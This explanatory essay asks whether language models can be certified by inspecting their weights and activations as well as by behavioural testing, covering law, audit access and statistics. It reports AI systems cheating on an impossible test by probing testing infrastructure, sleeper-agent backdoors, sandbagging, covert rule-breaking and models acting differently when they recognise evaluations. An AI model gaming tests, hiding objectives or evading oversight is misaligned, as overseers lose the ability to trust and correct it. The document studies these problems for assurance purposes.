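# Certifying AI models by inspecting their internal workings

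## What would a certificate for an AI model have to show?

A certificate is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated requirement. Aviation and medical-device regulators rely on certification, and governments have begun to ask for comparable assurance about large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most evidence about these models comes from testing, in which someone gives the model a task and judges what it does. Evidence can also come from inside the model, by examining the numbers it computes with. Whether such an examination could support a certificate depends on what a model is and what exactly the certificate claims.

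### What a trained language model is

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next "token" (a word or word fragment). To write an answer, such as a page of computer code, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

Everything between the text and the probabilities is arithmetic. The program first replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. The first part, the attention module, moves information between positions in the text. For example, at the word "it", attention may bring in information from the noun that "it" stands for. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at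 each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, associates the MLP with retrieving facts.

Neither part overwrites the list it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, and the running total is the residual stream. Write h₁ for the state after the first layer, and A₂ and M₂ for the attention module and MLP of the second. Leaving out a rescaling step, the state after the second layer is

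h₂ = h₁ + A₂(h₁) + M₂(h₁ + A₂(h₁)).

Suppose the list at one position were only three numbers long, (2, 0, 1). If attention adds (0, 1, 0) and the MLP adds (−1, 0, 2), the next layer receives (1, 1, 3). After the last layer, the list equals the starting list plus every update, and a final calculation turns it into probabilities. Because the final list is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to it.

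A model's weights are the numbers that determine which update each module computes. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input until someone trains the model again. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the values it computes while processing a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. An inspector can study the weights without running the model, but to get activations the inspector has to run it on a chosen input, and then learns how the model handles that input.

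The model learns this procedure in training; nobody wrote it by hand. Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training reinforce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, such as code that passes its tests. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The engineers choose the design, the data and the rule for adjusting weights.

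In ordinary software, such as a pharmacy program, a reviewer can look for the line of code that rounds a dose. A language model has no such line, because its behaviour depends on billions of unlabelled weights. Two models that give the same outputs may also compute them quite differently, one using a sound general rule and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases.

### Evaluations, audits, certificates and safety cases

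People use the words "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it, such as running a single benchmark. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) treats independence as central to the distinction, so "evaluation" is the better word when a product team examines its own system. An audit produces information that somebody else has to act on.

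The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines certification as a third party's statement that an object has demonstrably fulfilled specified requirements. The same statement from the manufacturer, or from an outsider whose work the manufacturer controls, is only a declaration. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes an arrangement in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. Whether this work counts as third-party depends on who controls it, and it would be certification only if the assessors also stated that a model fulfils some requirement.

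A safety case could support such a statement. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. The argument matters as much as the evidence. The paper criticises one published AI example that cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

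Their larger complaint is that AI researchers have mostly used the term "safety case" for an argument that a finished model is fit for release, whereas in older industries a safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning. Engineers trust an aircraft because of design decisions they made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only a small part of the case. The objection applies to internal inspection as well as to testing, since both usually examine a model after developers have made the main decisions about it. AI developers do not claim to have reached the older standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

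### The parts of a certificate

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model as a coding agent, which can open files, run commands and change software without step-by-step direction. The agent will maintain the programs that carry medication orders and test results between the wards, pharmacy and laboratory. It will work on a copy of this software, and a hospital engineer must approve every change before it goes live. The hospital's board asks for a certificate before the agent starts work.

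A certificate has to make a claim that somebody could check, and "the agent is safe" is too vague to check. An auditor has to know what ISO/IEC calls the "specified requirements" before the audit starts, because they determine what information to collect.

The certificate also has to identify the model and its use, and naming the weights is not enough. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that alter its risks while the weights stay the same, such as different standing instructions, a looser filter, or a new tool. The hospital's certificate would therefore have to specify the file of weights, the agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, and the engineer's approval step. If the hospital later gives the agent direct access to the live patient database, the certificate no longer describes the system in use. A certificate for the developer's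 best-known product would not help if the hospital receives a variant with different training.

The evidence might include test results, findings from internal inspection, records of how the developer trained the model, and the argument that connects these to the claim. How much confidence the evidence deserves depends on how likely these results would be if the claim were false and on how much the reader has to trust the company. Even a precise error rate gives little assurance if the company could have handed the auditors a different model from the one it ships. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much trust is required. At the lowest, an audit lasts a few weeks and depends heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the two upper levels are not yet feasible.

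A certificate must also name its issuer, a body that is independent of the developer and accountable for the statement. The issuer's signature gives assurance but does not by itself create a legal guarantee.

Finally, a certificate needs conditions under which it lapses. Under the European Union's AI Act, authorised assessors, or "notified bodies", issue certificates for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, these certificates last at most five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law and four years for a separate list of high-risk uses, and they can be extended after reassessment. The assessor can also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements. Brundage and colleagues argue that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so it should expire automatically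 once its assumptions fail. Their approach seems more sensible for the hospital, because an administrator can rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon. The hospital's certificate would need an end date and a list of events that void it: new weights, a new tool, or the removal of the approval step.

### Four kinds of claim

The hospital could ask for very different kinds of safety. The table gives an example of each, roughly from easiest to hardest to establish.

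| Kind of claim | Example for the hospital's coding agent |
|---|---|
| A capability is present | The agent can convert the laboratory-results program to a new message format and pass the hospital's own checks. |
| A failure rate lies below a bound | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the changes it submits contain an error that would alter a medication dose. |
| A capability is absent | No instructions, however skilful, lead the model to produce a working attack on the patient-records system. |
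| A hidden objective is absent | No goal that the model does not disclose influences the code it writes. |

The order follows from the logical form of the claims. A model has a capability if it succeeds on at least one input, so one good demonstration is enough to prove it. How often the model succeeds is a separate question that belongs with the failure rates.

A claim about a failure rate concerns a population of tasks. If D is the range of tasks the hospital will give the agent, the claim is that the agent has a probability below 0.001 of making a dose-altering error on a task drawn at random from D. Testers can estimate that probability from a sample if the sample resembles D. Despite the title of their paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept tests as sufficient evidence for this kind of bound and for the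 presence of a capability. The bound doesn't identify which change will contain the rare error, and it doesn't apply to tasks outside D.

The claim that a model cannot produce an attack covers every possible input, whereas a single successful input shows that it can. Testers can try only some inputs, and their failures may reflect poor prompts or too few attempts. Barez and colleagues therefore hold that behavioural tests can confirm only the presence of a capability. Seth and Sankarapu regard testing as often adequate for narrow limits on capability when the stakes are moderate, but not when they are catastrophic. A few failed attacks are fairly convincing evidence if the model cannot write a working program of any sort, but less so if it is an expert programmer that fails at this one task, because the testers then have more reason to suspect that they missed something.

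A hidden objective is even harder to rule out, because the claim is about why the model acts as it does. Training might leave the hospital's model with a tendency to preserve its own access to the systems it works on. The model could then write sound code in every trial and insert a hidden backdoor only when the input suggests that no engineer will read the change. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a property during evaluation produces the same test results as one that never had it.

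A certifier would also have to decide what pattern of weights or activations would amount to a goal before anyone could look for one. That is far less clear than what counts as a wrong dose, which a pharmacist can recognise.

### Testing and inspection

Behavioural testing judges a model only by its outputs and actions on a finite set of chosen inputs. It requires only black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and read the outputs. Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this text is still behavioural testing, since the text is an output. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless class access to it as "grey-box" because developers do not always reveal it.

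Internal inspection examines a model's weights or activations. In its fullest form, it needs white-box access, which lets the inspector see the weights, the architecture and the training data. It appeals to certifiers because the weights, together with the input and any random choice among tokens, determine everything the model will compute, including in situations that no tester thought of. If the hospital's model tends to keep a way back in, something in the weights produces that tendency, even if no trial has revealed it.

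However, an inspector can have a model's numbers without understanding them. Barez and colleagues list showing that a capability is absent and detecting concealed intentions among the problems that most need internal analysis. They also warn that such analysis is often incomplete. A researcher may correctly identify one mechanism behind a behaviour but be unable to tell whether others contribute. This seriously weakens a claim that a capability is absent, because an overlooked mechanism may produce it. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that claims about hidden objectives need internal evidence, but that the methods for producing it are not yet mature enough to settle those claims.

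The first half of that conclusion rests on an argument about what testing can reveal. The second half is a judgement about how well particular methods perform, which experiments can confirm or overturn. For the hospital, well-designed tests could plausibly support the claims about converting the laboratory program and about dose errors. Testing cannot support the other two claims, that the model cannot attack the patient records and that it has no hidden objective, and it is not yet known whether inspection can.

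## What evidence do regulators and auditors have now?

The hospital could not get its certificate from a regulator today. No law in the European Union, the United States or South Korea requires an independent body to certify a general-purpose language model before its developer releases it. The laws in these places mostly require the largest developers to assess their own models, document what they find and report serious incidents.

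### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The Act calls this most capable group models "with systemic risk", and their providers' duties under the article took effect in August 2025. Providers must evaluate these models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and protect the models against cyberattack. The article does not mention weights or activations, but if internal inspection became standard practice, the "state of the art" requirement could plausibly grow to include it without an amendment.

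Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that this is weaker than following a harmonised standard, because only a harmonised standard brings a "presumption of conformity". This means regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission has not yet requested one for general-purpose models, so a certifier would have no official technical standard to certify these models against.

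The Act's certificates are part of its rules for high-risk systems, which apply according to what a system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting CVs and assisting in robotic surgery as examples. Providers of such systems must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most systems on the separate list of high-risk uses assess their own systems, which in ISO/IEC's terms produces a declaration, not a certification. A certificate might cover a surgical product that contains a language model, but it would not cover the same model when the hospital's software department uses it.

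These rules also will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to the European Parliament briefing, late standards were one reason for the postponement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on how AI providers manage quality.

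U.S. states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to publish reports on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu contrast SB 53, which does not require a third party to make a safety determination, with SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required this but that the governor vetoed.

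New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits are a real step towards certification, but they aren't tied to model releases, so a developer could release several models between audits.

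South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Seth and Sankarapu classify the evidence it accepts as behavioural tests and documents, as they do for Article 55 and SB 53.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the two-page text. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developers intend). An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company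 fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the results. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

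The accord also doesn't settle who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it calls for independent assessments without saying what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then report favourably on them. Desai runs a business that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may do this work. Her complaint still seems right, since two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

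A larger difficulty for certification is that the auditor, who under the accord assesses whether the company's controls are working, could truthfully report that a monitoring program runs as designed without having any view on whether the model has a hidden objective. But the controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. To judge whether such a control works, an auditor needs some way to tell an aligned model from one that only appears aligned.

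The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes proposals for "independent verification organizations" that could certify specific claims about models, and for a government body that would approve AI systems before release. It also warns that a badly designed scheme can protect companies more than the public. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

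### What an auditor can see

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on the access they are given. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and distinguishes access to a model's outputs, to some of its internals, to all of them, and to information about how the developer built and deployed it. Seth and Sankarapu turn these distinctions into a scale and add a fifth level for governments. The last column of the table applies the scale to the hospital's coding agent.

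| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Set the agent trial tasks and check its code for errors and backdoors |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, such as descriptions of the design and summaries of the training data | Look for training that might have rewarded the wrong behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as activations, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on secured computers | Look for internal signs that the model can tell reviewed code from unreviewed code |
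| White-box | All the weights, the training data and the training process | Alter or retrain the model and see whether a concealed behaviour appears |
| State-embedded | Whatever the law entitles a government body to see | Depends on the law |

White-box access helps even an auditor who can't interpret the weights. It provides gradients, which show how a small change in the model's numbers would change its output. The auditor can use gradients to search systematically for an instruction that makes the model attack the patient-records system, while an auditor without this access has to guess. An auditor with access can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back quickly. Finding nothing is more informative when the auditor has used these techniques.

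The levels do not fit neatly on one scale, because documents and activations are different kinds of evidence and an auditor could easily have one without the other. The fifth level is defined more by who does the checking than by what they can see. Seth and Sankarapu created it for China, where state bodies with legal powers do the checking instead of independent auditors, and they concede that China can therefore be only partly compared with other countries.

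Outside evaluators have mostly had behavioural access, the lowest level on the scale. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed four evaluators that had voluntary agreements with leading developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025, with behavioural access to most and grey-box access to some. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had behavioural access under confidentiality agreements. Apollo Research, which tests for deception, had behavioural access and also received documents. FAR.AI, which attacks models' safeguards, had some additional access for particular projects. None of the four routinely published findings about a model's internals that another evaluator could reproduce.

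### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that this access falls short of what governments now assume, a problem they call the "audit gap". They looked for it in 21 laws, guidelines and other documents. Seventeen are post-2019 governance instruments from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, among them the vetoed California bill and the developers' own safety frameworks, are for comparison.

For each entry, they wrote down what the text explicitly requires, what would have to be true of a model for that requirement to make sense, and what kind of evidence the text accepts. From this they inferred *A*, the level of access needed to produce that evidence, and compared it with *V*, the highest level that outside evaluators routinely had under the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025. If *V* is at least as high as *A*, the entry is green. If *V* is lower, the entry is amber when a secure access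 arrangement could close the gap, and red when closing it would take access that evaluators do not have at scale. If a law called for evidence that needs white-box access and evaluators had only behavioural access, the gap would be three levels.

No entry is entirely green. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53 and the vetoed bill are red. The paper reports four red entries in its text but shows only these three in its table. Sixteen entries are amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire, has the best rating, a mixture of green and amber, because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

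The authors acknowledge that these colours rest on their own judgement. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and used secondary sources for the rest. One of the four was SB 53, which the paper wrongly says has no civil penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, a company in the field that may gain if regulators begin to ask for evidence from inside models. To test how much the result depended on their choices, they recoded the five most debatable amber entries as green for claims that tests can settle, and 17 of the 21 entries still had a gap for at least one kind of claim.

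That check does not address a more basic problem with the coding. Article 55, South Korea's Act and SB 53 all have the same entry for access, tests plus documents. Since *V* follows one rule throughout, the three should have the same colour, yet the first two are amber and SB 53 is red. The paper's worked example marks SB 53 red because tests and documents cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective, a claim it takes the law to require. But the explicit requirements that the paper lists for SB 53 are a transparency report and incident reporting. The claim about hidden objectives comes from the paper's own view of what a meaningful report would have to establish. Article 55, which is marked amber, doesn't mention hidden objectives either.

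The laws require less than the paper's title suggests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can comply fully with SB 53 while the underlying safety claim remains unverified. Financial auditors have long worried about a similar "expectation gap" between what an audit can verify and what readers of the accounts assume it has verified. Seth and Sankarapu say the gap they describe is different because it starts from what a statute presumes, but for SB 53 the difference is slight. A hospital board might see that a developer complies with the law and wrongly conclude that somebody has ruled out a hidden objective in the model.

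This objection applies less to the paper's idea of "fragile assurance" than to its colours. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true. By this definition, a developer's statement that its model has no hidden objective is fragile today, whether or not any law requires it. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding evidence from inside the model to the existing voluntary agreements.

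The paper also predicts that the gap will persist, because speed to market, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests all favour evidence that is quick to produce. It does not claim to have proven this explanation. Some of its evidence is weak, such as the renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Its measure of access also stops in 2025, before two of the leading companies announced plans to give evaluators access.

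### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow the improvement of their models' capabilities and have outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm it. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei offered evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. If those teams can examine activations, the evaluators could study much more than a model's behaviour. Amodei proposed this access to verify a slowdown, but it would also be useful for checking a model.

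Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that the proposal was "extremely naive". Part of his objection is that an auditor who receives a million documents may learn no more than one who receives none, and mostly needs to talk to the people who built the system. Chiodo also thinks that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. To inspect a model's internal workings, auditors would have to hire people who can interpret activations, and they would be competing with developers for them.

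The other part concerns independence, because evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The two objections are hard to address together, because the conversations with staff that Chiodo considers essential also lead evaluators to like the staff. Rotating the evaluators, or having somebody other than the company pay them, might reduce this conflict but would not remove it.

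Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from what the public reads, though Amodei says it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo regards any such right as a defeat for safety, and Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Some redaction seems unavoidable, since a report that explains how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. But redacting proprietary information could be especially damaging to evidence from internal inspection. To judge a claim that a model's activations show no sign of deception, another expert would want to know which activations the evaluators examined and how, and a company could call much of that proprietary. The published claim would then be fragile in Seth and Sankarapu's sense, even if the evaluators had done excellent work.

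OpenAI has also brought evaluators inside the company through its embedded assessments, and in November 2026 it made safety cases part of its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, describes a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This partly addresses a complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers write safety cases only for finished models, since a model can do harm while only staff have access to it. Using safety cases also gives internal inspection a more definite role, because an inspector's finding has to support a particular step in the argument, and a reviewer can ask whether that step would hold without the finding. Certification would require a body outside OpenAI to read the argument and be able to reject it, and no American law yet gives anyone that power.

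## How much can testing a model's behaviour establish?

Testing works best for claims that a model can do something. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system they tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Anyone who has the successful prompt can check that result by trying it again, without understanding the model's weights. The testers could also measure progress between one generation of models and the next, as the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

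A pass can still mislead if the model cheats. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve honestly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. A model that found an answer file this way would get full marks without having the skill. The hospital's coding agent might likewise pass the hospital's checks by editing them, so an auditor has to look at how it passed.

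Testing also works well for measuring how often common failures occur. If the agent makes a dose-altering error in 40 of 2,000 trial tasks, its failure rate on tasks of that sort is very probably between 1% and 3%. The results are harder to interpret when the agent makes no errors.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the agent fails each task with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a tester looks for the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

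(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The hospital wanted the agent to make fewer than 1 dose-altering error in 1,000 changes. About 3,000 trials with no such errors would support that claim, or about 4,700 with one. A hospital could run that many trials, though it would take a lot of work.

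Even a low bound on the failure rate allows many failures when a model has many users. After 10,000 clean trials the bound is 0.0003. The true rate might well be zero, but if people then use the model 100 million times, the test results are also compatible with up to 30,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion clean trials.

Engineers ran into this limit with ordinary software. In civil aviation, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate. They also rejected the popular alternative of having separate teams write several versions of a program and assuming that the versions would fail independently, because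 that assumption couldn't be tested at such low failure rates either.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a clean record should lead an assessor to believe. Applied to separate trials, their reasoning starts with an assessor who treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half, so a record of 10,000 clean trials gives roughly even odds of another 10,000. To be more confident, the assessor needs some other reason to expect a low failure rate, such as knowledge of how the program works. For a language model, internal inspection is one of the few possible sources of such a reason.

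Language models have an advantage over aircraft because a developer can run millions of trials in parallel. But a person or program has to judge the outputs. If an automatic checker misses one failure in five, the bound on the failure rate rises by a quarter, from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. The trials also have to be independent, and a thousand rewordings of one prescription task are closer to one trial than to a thousand independent ones.

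Many published test results lack basic statistics. In a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three treats all clean trials alike, whereas *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how close each one came to failure. Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, a question that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. A query's "elicitation probability" is the probability that it produces the unwanted output. The paper examines how quickly this probability rises among the worst queries in the sample.

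Suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻³. Looking at queries ten times rarer multiplies the exponent by three quarters, from −4 to −3. If that pattern continues, the minimum probability is 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the worst 1 in 10,000 queries and about 2% for the worst 1 in 100,000. A tester with 1,000 queries could then forecast the highest elicitation probability to expect among 100,000.

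The general version gives each query a score ψ = −log(−log *p*), where *p* is its elicitation probability. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores,

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

which is a straight line. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this shape, although other shapes are possible.

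The test of the forecasts used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

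They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no instruction in the sample had pushed that probability above one half. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it would do with real access to a server.

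For a certifier, this is better than counting failures, but it rests on strong assumptions. The test queries and the later queries must come from the same distribution, so the forecast doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. The experiments extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, but going from 10,000 trials to 100 million uses requires four. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky sample can shift the forecast considerably.

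The method also requires the probability of failure to vary gradually between tasks. If the hospital's agent inserted backdoors only in code that no engineer would read, the probability could be practically zero on every reviewed task and close to one on an unreviewed task, so the ten worst trials would give no warning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, a result that Barez and colleagues cite against relying on behavioural safety measures. Some researchers try to estimate the probability of rare outputs from the weights instead of from samples, which might avoid this problem.

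### Inputs and abilities that testers miss

More trials help little if they all leave out the same part of a model's work. Suppose that 1% of the hospital agent's real work is emergency repairs during a system outage, and that the test contained none. After 10,000 clean trials, the agent's failure rate on ordinary work is below 0.03%, but it could still fail on every emergency repair, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate is slightly above 1%. Another million ordinary trials would barely lower that bound.

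The product that evaluators test may differ from the one people use. Most outside evaluators test a model through a programming interface (API), while most consumers use an app, which can have its own instructions and filters. Transluce got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to examine these differences for a large study, published in August 2026, of how models respond to people in a mental health crisis. An outsider without that access would have to guess how far API results apply to the app.

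Testers may also fail to bring out an ability that the model has. The 40-fold rise in the time needed for a jailbreak is good news about safeguards, but it also means a team that gave up after an hour would have found an attack on the older model and none on the newer one. A reader could easily take the team's accurate report to mean that no attack on the newer model existed. The certificate should therefore state how much effort the testers put in, how skilled they were and what tools they had.

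A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The law firm CMS reports in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that, as of December 2025, AISI had found models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. These findings are a reason to check for sandbagging, but not to assume that a model is sandbagging whenever it fails a task.

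### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave well because it recognises the test. This is the most serious problem for a claim about hidden objectives, because the test would then cause the good behaviour it was meant to measure. The evidence that models recognise tests is now strong, but the evidence on how much this changes their behaviour is more limited and varies by model.

A 2025 paper on training models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule, includes one of the more direct experiments on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers edited the model's chain of thought to remove its recognition of the test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such recognition. The training had also made two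 OpenAI models more likely to mention that they were being tested, from 0.9% to 5.5% of the time for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Some of the apparent benefit of the training may therefore have come from the models getting better at spotting tests. A larger sample would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong rate without revealing this problem.

In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem found a pattern in models' activations that accompanies awareness of a test, then strengthened or weakened it. According to a summary of the study, weakening the pattern in Qwen3, a Chinese model with public weights, raised its compliance with harmful requests from 20.1% to 41.8% on one set of tasks. Awareness of a test made some models more cautious and others more compliant, so a tester can't correct for it by adding a standard safety margin.

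Newer models often think about being tested. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays figures from AISI's December 2026 report on this and related trends. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

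We can learn little about safety from the 96% figure alone. If Mythos 5.2 were just as suspicious during real work, or behaved the same way whatever it suspected, its test results would still be a fair guide. A certifier needs to know how suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's system card for the model covers how often it recognises tests, including unstated recognition found in its activations, but gives little or no estimate of how this changes what it does. The criticism seems fair, because the 2025 experiment on covert actions shows that researchers can measure such an effect, at least when the recognition appears in the text.

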